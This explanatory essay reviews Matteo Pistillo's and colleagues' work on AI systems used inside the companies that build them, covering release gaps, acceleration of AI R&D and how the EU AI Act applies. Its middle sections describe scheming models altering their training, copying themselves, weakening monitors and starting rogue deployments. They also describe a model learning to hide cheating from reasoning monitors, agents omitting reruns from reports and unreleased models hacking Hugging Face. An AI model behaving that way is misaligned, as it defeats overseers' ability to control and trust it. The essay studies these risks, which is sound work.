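# Matteo Pistillo on the risks of AI systems used inside the companies that build them

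## What is internal deployment, and why does Pistillo think it differs from public release?

AI companies use their new models themselves before they sell them. Engineers write code with a new model and researchers run experiments with it, sometimes for months before a customer sees it. People who work on AI policy call this internal deployment. External deployment means making a system available to customers or the public.

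Matteo Pistillo is a lawyer who co-wrote the first long report on the risks of internal deployment. He handled international commercial disputes at the law firm Cleary Gottlieb and studied technology regulation at Stanford, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Matteo Pistillo*. He now works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals their developers did not intend. In some of his earlier work, he asked how developers could spot the early components of powerful abilities and disclose them securely before releasing a model.

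In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that the most advanced AI systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them, where outsiders cannot see what they do. Charlotte Stix, who heads Apollo's governance team, led the report, but all nine authors share its claims. Pistillo alone wrote a December 2025 legal memorandum on how the EU's AI Act applies to internal use.

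Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Their definition of a system includes the trained model and the prompts and databases around it, since these change what the model can do. They limit their argument to highly advanced systems with broad abilities, because most small in-house tools pose little danger.

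Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object to the word "exclusively". In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, they deliberately count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not customers can use it too. The objection is fair, because under the 2025 definition a model that helps to train its successor stops being internally deployed on the day it goes on sale, even though its work in the company has not changed. The 2025 definition still covers the right cases for the narrower question of what outsiders cannot see.

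### Three differences from a public release

One difference is that a model used internally may be less tested and have weaker safeguards than a released one. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes test results at about the same time. Stix and colleagues could not tell whether companies ran the same tests before their own staff began using a model, and they suspected that developers often learn what a system can do by using it. A company can also put a model to work internally before adding safeguards. It has reasons to leave them weak, because safeguards often make a model less capable and the company doesn't have to worry about internal use embarrassing it in front of customers.

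Their example is the "helpful-only" model, which complies with every request, including harmful ones. Companies experiment with such models in their research, while customers get a version that has been trained further to refuse some requests. If a company runs its internal tools on the helpful-only version, employees can use abilities that are unavailable in the public version. Anthropic confirmed in the system card (the published safety report) for its Claude Mythos Preview model that a helpful-only version with no safeguards existed, and that it used this version in some risk tests. This does not establish that staff use such models for everyday work.

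Another factor is a system's affordances and permissions, meaning the resources it can reach and what it may do with them. The authors sort permissions loosely into access, write and execute. A system with access permission can read the company's code or use its computing clusters. With write permission it can create new resources, such as the code for training a later model, and with execute permission it can run that code without waiting for an engineer. In the extreme case, a system could have all three permissions over its own weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), over its own oversight, or over its successor's. The authors had no public evidence of what permissions companies granted in 2025, and they called this part of their analysis speculative.

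"Privileged access" is their term for who can use the system before outsiders do. This may be the whole company, including contractors, or just one team or a handful of leaders. Narrow access means fewer people could misuse the system, but also that fewer know what it can do and what it is for. Other AI systems may also be users, possibly the only ones. Access can also include the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request. An employee who can rewrite it could tell the system to always serve that employee's interests.

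"Privileged application" covers what the users then do with the system. At the low end of the scale, someone asks for help with a task of their own. Further along, the system takes over part of a workstream, and people or other systems act on its output. At the high end, it is a virtual worker that makes its own decisions on a project, or it replaces whole teams. Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggest that last summer the company's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps) were supporting work on a very large scale but were not quite independent workers. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. Yet people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight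 hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

### Why keep the best model inside?

Stix and colleagues give two reasons why a company might not sell a model it has spent a fortune on training. First, AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do their job may be worth more in the company's laboratory than on the market. Second, going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions could speed up the company's progress so much that licence fees would look small by comparison.

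The other reason is rivalry. Several companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. If the first to succeed gains a lead that nobody can close, a company might stop releasing its best systems and stop talking about them, because every public release would help competitors catch up. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* likewise argues that it makes little sense for a company to sell rivals the systems that speed up its own research.

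Some AI researchers expect this too. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question thought companies would keep research-capable models internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and participants also named reasons to release, such as the money from sales and a culture of boasting about new abilities. One participant expected companies to train a large model, never release it, and "distill" it into cheaper models for sale, which means training the smaller models on the larger one's outputs. This would let a company earn revenue while keeping its head start.

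### The gap in 2025 and in 2026

In April 2025 there was little public evidence to test these claims, as Pistillo and his co-authors acknowledged. OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It had finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it available in early 2024. An Anthropic employee had told a journalist that the company already had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out.

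These cases show that the gap existed, but they are poor evidence for the two incentives. OpenAI reported spending the six months before GPT-4's release on safety research, risk assessment and further development, and Stix and colleagues themselves commended OpenAI's caution over Voice Engine.

More is now known about internal deployment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk report. Companies have also begun to publish the dates of their internal deployments. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026. It then released the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems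 and web browsers. The public got a model of that class on 9 June, fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff did, going by the date of Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

OpenAI's gap with GPT-6 Astra was probably shorter. According to the company's figures, experiments with Astra-class models were under way by early August at the latest, and it released Astra on 3 September. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex, wrote that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available", in a post reproduced in Liberty's *Living One Model Ahead* (2026). He added that productivity had risen so much that some plans moved forward by about six months. Sottiaux had a new product to promote, so he may have overstated the gain. Still, his post is a first-hand account of the advantage predicted in 2025.

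Both gaps were shorter than GPT-4's in calendar time. But Patel (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the same number of weeks means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. Patel also expects the calendar gap to widen, because a public release takes legal work, product design and extra safeguards, which distract a company from building the next model.

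Release has also become a matter of degree. In June, Anthropic launched what it described as two configurations of one new model. Claude Fable 5, which is for general use, passes certain requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to trusted partners. Fable 5 customers therefore get the company's newest model without some of the abilities that matter most for safety. The 2025 definition doesn't clearly cover this kind of partial release.

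Some models have not been released at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than any model on the market. One was the research version of Claude behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that had gone unsolved for more than 150 years. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

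The stated motive in these cases is safety, which is not among the incentives Stix and colleagues listed. Fear of misuse held back Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra over cybersecurity concerns. The motive may matter less to an outsider than it seems, because a company whose staff keep using a model gets the same head start whether it withholds the model out of caution or to beat a rival.

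Companies also need to earn money, which pushes them to release their models. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, argued that companies recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Every week of delay shortens that period. Customers also switch quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most AI traffic on the web platform Vercel ran on models less than two months old. This pressure is strong enough to explain why the leading companies keep releasing models, but it does not force them to release their best one, since a weaker or more restricted version can bring in the revenue. So the claim that advanced systems are used inside companies first has held up well. The bolder forecast, that many systems would stay inside for their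 whole working lives, is still open. The strongest models of late 2026 are unreleased, but they may still come out, as Astra did after August.

### Was internal use ungoverned?

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made much of the argument in January 2025, three months before the Apollo group did. METR criticized the practice of testing a model just before public release. That practice suits products such as cars and toys, where the buyer bears most of the risk, but a powerful model can harm the public before its release. Outsiders may steal it, employees may secretly misuse it, and an AI agent may sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control. METR asked companies, at a minimum, to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

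Stix and colleagues cite METR's post repeatedly. Their main additions were a way to describe internal use, a review of laws and of other dangerous industries, and a set of proposed oversight bodies. METR went further on one point, treating possession of a model as a hazard in itself because a thief can take a model that nobody is using. The Apollo group set theft aside and began from use.

The group also claimed more than METR had. It wrote in the report's summary that governance of internal deployment "appears absent", which was too strong, as the report's own footnote 78 shows. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already mentioned risk from insiders, aimed to ensure safe use by its own employees, and counted autonomous AI research among the abilities that could trigger safeguards. OpenAI's newly revised Preparedness Framework covered "significant agents deployed only internally". Both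 documents are frontier safety policies, in which a company promises to test its models and to apply safeguards when they cross set thresholds. The group wanted companies to commit to testing a system before staff start using it and to deciding from the result whether staff may use it, but did not find that commitment spelled out.

Later events mostly support this narrower complaint. For *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked companies what testing they required before broad internal use. OpenAI's answer referred to models that had reached, or that it expected to reach, "Critical", the top level of its framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach that level in cybersecurity, sixteen months after the Apollo group published. Only then did the company describe alignment tests that could block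 a model from internal use, followed by a period of restricted access. Some of its new controls came after unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Anthropic acted earlier, holding a 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before opening it to staff, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Anthropic said that it had done this "for the first time", which is fair evidence that its earlier models did not go through such a review before staff could use them.

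A day of testing was too short to reveal Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that this behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. OpenAI had a similar experience with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, which behaved in unwanted ways that the company's deployment tests had missed. OpenAI said it caught the problems because it had limited the model's use and was monitoring it.

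## How could AI used inside a company escape control or concentrate power?

Monitoring works less well on an AI system that tries to hide things, which is the kind Stix and colleagues worried about. They described two ways internal deployment could end badly. One is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The other is a few people gaining enormous power by controlling the system, which could happen even if it does exactly what they tell it. Both depend on automated AI R&D, the use of AI systems to design, train or improve other AI systems.

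### Can training produce a system that hides its goals?

Developers train a model by rewarding the behaviour they want, which can go wrong in at least two ways. They may reward the wrong behaviour by mistake, for instance when a flawed test gives full marks to a program that cheats. Or the model may behave well in training for a reason that doesn't carry over to real work, such as having learned to please the people who rate it. Researchers call a system misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers intended.

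Stix and colleagues add the hypothesis that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, known as instrumental convergence. A system working on a months-long research project is more likely to finish it if it has plenty of computing power and nobody shuts it down. So it could come to seek resources and avoid shutdown without any malice. If its developers would object, hiding its actions would help it succeed, so Stix and colleagues see scheming as a likely result of misalignment. Such a system might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or sabotage research that would make its successors better behaved.

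Their example is a system with the broad mission to "improve AI R&D". It cuts the cost of training to a third, which impresses its developers, and they give it harder work and more freedom. Then ethics reviews and legal checks slow it down, and some people try to change its goal. The system finds ways around these obstacles. Because its results look good, it is rewarded for the workarounds too. Over time, seeking power and avoiding oversight become lasting drives, and in the extreme case they replace the original mission.

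The last step has the weakest support. A system can learn to evade one rule in one task without acquiring a lasting goal, and developers who notice can train against it. In 2025, the only evidence the authors could cite was what they called incompetent scheming in controlled experiments.

There is better evidence for the earlier steps. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model when its written reasoning, the working it produces before an answer, revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The penalty was meant to stop the cheating, but the model learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning and often went on cheating. This still falls well short of scheming, because a model can hide its cheating without having any goal beyond the task itself.

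### What would research work give such a system?

To do AI research, a system needs much of the access to code, computing power and the training of later models that section 1 described. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which a scheming system behaves as expected at first while it alters its own training, makes hidden copies of itself and weakens the software that monitors it. It could secretly research how to escape and try to pass its goals on to its successors. Later it might covertly take control of the company or launch cyberattacks on infrastructure. By the time anyone noticed, millions of copies might be running across the company and its partners, and switching them all off could be extremely hard.

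No company has reported anything like the whole of this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, provides the best evidence on part of it. METR asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The companies let METR read their internal models' raw reasoning and told it how they used and monitored the models. METR then assessed the agents' means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring.

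METR was judging what could have happened and did not claim that it had. The companies could also withdraw from the exercise without anyone announcing it, and METR admitted to leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The main limitation is the assessment's age, since the models date from February and March and METR expected possible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

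Harm has already reached outsiders in at least one case, the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems before they had gone on sale. METR has investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The incident is strong evidence that a model can break into outside systems before its release, but weaker evidence of scheming, because an agent can break in to finish a task without a hidden long-term aim.

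How much influence a system gains over its successors also depends on how good a researcher it is, and two studies from October 2026 give very different impressions of this. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, using eight AI research tasks such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested only described its experiments, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran them on a single chip, for at most 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same rules and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

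A model's score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a result divided by the time the model needed, so a model that takes ten hours to match the expert's 20-hour result scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably better than the best expert, though by how much is unclear. The leading models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring the time they took, had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

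In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) gave AI models a harder test. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a new training method. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Two newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still didn't match the human method.

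The two studies are compatible. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the problem and a quick, clean way to score each attempt. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, both models they tried became roughly half as efficient. Owen and Bye's models also had to find the idea, and they were compared against a method that had already succeeded. It's unclear whether the gap shows that models can't invent. In TasteVal, none of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the human ones, so this may reflect the tasks more than the models.

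Other evidence from open-ended work supports the sceptics. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws on two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on questions from unpublished papers, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected the results.

How the models failed in Epoch AI's test may matter more to the argument about scheming than their scores, because a system doesn't have to be a brilliant researcher to mislead the people who rely on its research. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better number, even though their reasoning included the point that this would inflate the result. Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how far this was intentional cheating.

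### Does each system speed up the next?

Stix and colleagues illustrate the speed-up with a sum about algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a model needs less computing power to perform equally well. They take it to improve 3x a year, so the same performance needs a third of the computing power a year later. If efficiency starts at E₀, then after t years it is

E(t) = E₀ × 3ᵗ.

Suppose an AI system helps with the research and efficiency grows 9x a year. A normal year's progress, which is a 3x gain, would then take half a year, because 9^0.5 = 3.

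This doubles the rate of progress, although the paper calls it a tripling. Gains of this kind multiply, so the natural way to measure their pace is on a logarithmic scale, and log 9 is twice log 3, which is why the time falls by half. A true tripling would give 3³ = 27x a year, and a normal year's progress would then take four months, because 27^(1/3) = 3.

The bigger problem is that the multiplier is fixed. Every year's worth of progress takes six months, so progress is fast but doesn't keep accelerating. The argument depends on feedback, where each better system shortens the wait for the next. If each year's worth took 10% less time than the one before, the first would take six months, the second 5.4 and the third about 4.9, and an unlimited number would fit into 60 months. Something would stop this before progress became infinite. If new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out,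 the intervals might barely shrink at all. Most of the disagreement about an "intelligence explosion" is over how long the intervals would keep shrinking, which a calculation with a fixed multiplier leaves out.

Even a steady doubling of the pace of development would make safety work harder. A three-month review takes up a quarter of a yearly development cycle but half of a six-month one. Companies also have a reason to start using each new system immediately, because it speeds up their research. If they miss a flaw, the flawed system helps build the next one.

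Checking AI systems may not speed up as much as building them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that the abilities models need for AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. They had models design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

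There is now evidence of this speed-up. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in late summer and autumn last year, and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate, based on an index of benchmark scores, was a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic.

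So something close to the doubling in the 2025 calculation has probably happened at one company, though on a broader measure than algorithmic efficiency. It is less clear whether the acceleration will compound, since one estimate of the pace can't show that the pace will keep rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, so the forecast depends heavily on that condition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which makes the conclusion hard for anyone else to check.

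AI companies differ in how close they say they are to their own warning thresholds. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, roughly a doubling of the earlier pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" level for AI self-improvement. According to the forecasters at FutureSearch, Google lists its Gemini 4 Argon model as having reached neither of its thresholds for automated AI R&D.

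### Would a shortage of computing power slow the loop?

One objection is that experiments take much more resources to run than to think of. A company with ten times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips can't run ten times as many large experiments. To run more, it would have to buy more chips and find the electricity to power them, and outsiders would notice. On this view, the loop is slower and easier to see than Stix and colleagues suggest.

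Besides computing power, work other than coding may hold up research. Kwa, a METR researcher, has argued that in that case faster coding can raise total code output only so far. If the other work takes half of everyone's time, output can at most double, however quickly AI writes code.

The usual reply is that a better researcher gets more out of each chip. Reaching the same result with half the experiments is like having a chip that runs twice as fast. TasteVal was built to measure this advantage. The reply is sound in principle, but the evidence comes from small tasks on single chips with rapid feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn also noticed that the best human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, so that they could ignore improvements too small to mean anything. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely took this step, and skipping it could become expensive when one experiment ties up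 thousands of chips.

A model could also save chip time by thinking more before each experiment, though thinking uses chips too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 do this, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 for 53% more money, but the uncertainty was wide enough to include no gain. Predicting a result without running the experiment would be best. Models have closed half the gap between a crude guess and the best possible prediction, but if the trend continues, they won't close 90% of it until about October 2030. For now, computing power does seem to slow the loop, but nobody outside the companies has good enough evidence to say how much.

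The claim about visibility is weaker. Outsiders can watch a company build a data centre, but they can't easily see how it divides the chips between customers and research. Stix and colleagues argued that gains from better software would leave few external signs, and the acceleration at Anthropic fits that well. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could attribute the change to a single jump with Mythos. Ruling that out required data on internal models, and the public has METR's estimate only because Anthropic gave the evaluators access.

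### Could a few people use it to take power?

Stix and colleagues think things could still go badly even if developers solve scheming and the system does just what they ask. Whoever gives the orders would command a huge AI workforce that works around the clock and can be copied at will. A company with such a workforce might beat human competitors in almost any industry. Regulators would struggle to keep up with its decisions, and employees would have less leverage because the company would hardly need them.

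Loss of control requires a system that disobeys its developers, so making systems more obedient reduces that risk. But it may increase the risk of concentrated power, where the danger is a system that obeys the wrong people.

Pistillo and his co-authors describe two routes from wealth to political power. In the first, which nobody plans, governments come to rely on a company's AI for strategy and defence, officials start to follow its advice, and elected institutions gradually lose control of decisions. The second is a deliberate coup. A company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next system and gradually start using it for their own ends. They might give it hidden loyalties, use it to hack automated military systems, or secretly develop weapons, and then block any response before resistance can organize.

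A coup carried out with AI could need fewer people than earlier coups did. A traditional plot needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse to take part or reveal the plan. If AI systems do that work, a handful of people might be enough. That is a good reason to take the idea seriously, though it doesn't show that the plan would succeed.

The coup scenario is entirely hypothetical, and no experiment or incident from 2026 tests it as a whole. The plotters would need a large lead over rival companies, a system willing to carry out illegal orders, and a way to defeat or take over armed forces. They would also need to keep the plan secret from colleagues and from governments with capable AI of their own. A few of these conditions exist in milder form. Companies have models that outsiders can't use, some without safeguards, and research at one company seems to have doubled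 its pace with little outward sign. These facts justify limiting who can give orders to a powerful internal system and keeping records of those orders, but they aren't enough to estimate the probability of a coup. The drift towards dependence is more believable because it requires far fewer things to go wrong and no conspirators.

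## Does the law already cover AI used only inside a company?

A company's own rules or the law could limit who may use a powerful internal system, and for what. Stix and colleagues searched more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU and found that "deploy" often means using an AI system, whether or not anyone sells it. A Vermont bill counted a company as a deployer if it operated a system "for internal use", and Colorado's AI Act, which did pass, defines deploying as using. A developer that uses its own model could therefore have a deployer's legal duties.

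Most of the texts were bills, however, and their duties often have little to do with the dangers of internal deployment. In one of the group's examples, a company uses AI to assign tasks to its research engineers. A proposed Washington law might have stopped the company from treating some engineers unfairly, but it wouldn't have required anyone to test the system for scheming. The EU's AI Act is more promising, because it is in force and includes duties to assess severe risks from the most capable models. Pistillo examined the Act again, on his own, eight months later.

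### Four ways into the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name, so Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, bases his case on the Act's definitions. Much of that case depends on the difference between a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of tasks, and an AI system, which combines a model with the tools and permissions that let it act.

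His most natural argument rests on the phrase "putting into service". Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Article 3(11) defines this as supplying a system for first use by a deployer or "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its European staff a new in-house system seems to meet this definition.

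The same article covers providers "placing on the market" an AI system, which Pistillo thinks could also include internal use. The definition requires supply for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free. In the EU's deforestation regulation, that phrase includes use in a trader's own business. The European Commission's guidelines also list use "for internal processes" as an example of placing a general-purpose model on the market. Pistillo has doubts about this argument because it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

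Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers located in the EU, wherever the AI system was developed. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, so the Act could cover a company whose European employees work with a coding agent built in California. Article 2(1)(c) also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output "is used in the Union". Output includes content, predictions, recommendations and decisions, so almost anything a research agent produces would qualify.

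### Are general-purpose models covered before release?

For general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market, not putting into service. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Together, these provisions can be read to mean that a model that never leaves the company is outside the Act, however powerful it is. Recital 97 supports this reading. Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law but are not themselves binding.

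Pistillo's best reply comes from another sentence of Recital 97. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work, so most internal use would meet this condition. He adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on narrow, weaker models and exempt those built on the most capable ones.

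But Recital 97 also sets a limit, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote and doesn't answer. The duties for models don't apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Much internal deployment fits that description. He could reply that an agent which writes code and produces training data for the next commercial model is essential to a product. This seems right for companies that keep selling models. The argument would be harder to make about a company that had stopped releasing what its best systems helped to build, which is the danger described in the 2025 report.

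Another objection is that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo thinks this exemption covers training and testing a new system but ends once the company makes it available for staff to use. He admits that it's unclear which activities are exempt. The exemption's limit would be hard to enforce, because a company that learns what a model can do by using it could describe months of ordinary work as testing.

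### Is automated AI R&D scientific research?

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The 2025 report dismissed this exemption as a mere recital. The memorandum corrects that mistake and discusses the exemption at greater length than any other objection, since an AI company could call much of its internal use research.

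Pistillo reads the exception narrowly. A general model that also helps to build products has more than one purpose, so it doesn't qualify. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, though the Act defines neither. Pistillo borrows a test from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research aims to develop a product or scale up production. He applies the test's two criteria, scale and purpose, to AI. Training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study it would be scientific. Finding ways to get more work out of the company's chips would be product-oriented, and so would most automated AI R&D.

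That is a sensible reading for an agent that works on the next commercial model, but both criteria are open to dispute. Pistillo points out that the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and still counts as science. Under the EU's data protection law, scientific research includes applied and privately funded work, so a company's lawyers could cite that law against REACH. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a new learning method can be a general discovery one year and the basis of a product the next.

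A company might also build a research-only system around a general model. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo accepts that, because of the "or", such a system could qualify for the exemption even though the model inside it does not. An agent used only for safety research would have a fairly good claim to the exemption, although safety research is one of the jobs in which a scheming system could do the most damage.

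Pistillo concludes that the Act applies to internal deployment unless the system exists solely for scientific research. He calls the question open but also says Article 2(1) sets a "clear-cut rule". That description is too strong, because so much of his case depends on one sentence in a recital.

### An American agent with European colleagues

Suppose an American company runs a research agent on servers in the United States, and engineers in its Dublin office use the agent's results to improve a training run. Under Article 2(1)(c), the EU AI Act covers the system even if nobody in Dublin can access it. If the engineers use the agent directly, they also count as deployers in the EU, and the company has arguably put the system into service there. The research exception doesn't apply, because the work feeds into a product.

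This may have little effect in practice. Most of the Act's duties for AI systems concern "high-risk" uses, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, and a research agent isn't obviously one of them. The duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks attach to the general-purpose model. Pistillo's argument that those duties apply depends on the company having put the system into service, which the Act defines as own use *in the Union*. If the company uses the system in America and sends only the results to Europe, that condition arguably isn't met. The company might therefore avoid the most important duties just by not letting its Dublin staff use the agent.

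A company that uses one of the most capable models internally and also sells it in Europe must assess the model's risks over its whole life, including its development. The main gap is for models that are never sold there.

### What happened when a case arrived

The Hugging Face attack was an early test of these arguments. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, published in August 2026, Küsters, a digital policy expert at the think tank cep, argued that the attack probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. An unreleased model had escaped from an internal test. Article 2(8) exempts such tests, and Article 55 requires incident reports only for models on the market. Küsters asked the Commission to clarify how companies should report such incidents. His view is partly compatible with Pistillo's, since an evaluation comes before internal deployment on either reading of the Act.

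The exemption in Article 2(8), however, doesn't cover testing in the real world. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported in September that it was unclear how this applies when a model breaks out of a contained test, and that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the Act needed an update. In October, Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents might not be. It could matter that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, took part alongside the unreleased model, because an attack only by models that a company never sells would be harder to bring under the Act.

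The law is also vague about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate security incident known as RubyGems. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the rules for general-purpose models, is more specific. It counts major cyberattacks as serious incidents and sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

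The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August. It can demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines of up to 3% of global turnover, though The Next Web reported that the responsible unit had just 36 people. In October it sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which their agents had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests don't settle whether the rules cover internal deployment, because both companies also sell models in the EU and have duties for those.

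### Would coverage be enough?

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, accept Pistillo's reading of the EU Act, but they rely on his memorandum for it and thank him for his feedback, so their agreement isn't independent support. More usefully, they ask what could go wrong even where a law applies. They compare the EU rules with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, and find three gaps.

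Both state laws require a company to review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, so it is unclear when the requirement applies. "Extensively" could refer to hours of use, the number of staff who use the model, or how much the company relies on the results.

Another gap is that internal systems change continuously, while assessments happen at fixed moments. A company might assess a system in January, then train it further every day in February and connect it to new tools. By March it could be far more capable, even though no single change was big enough to require a new assessment. The EU's Code of Practice ties reassessment to material changes in what a model can do, which is better than a fixed date, but the company largely decides which changes count as material.

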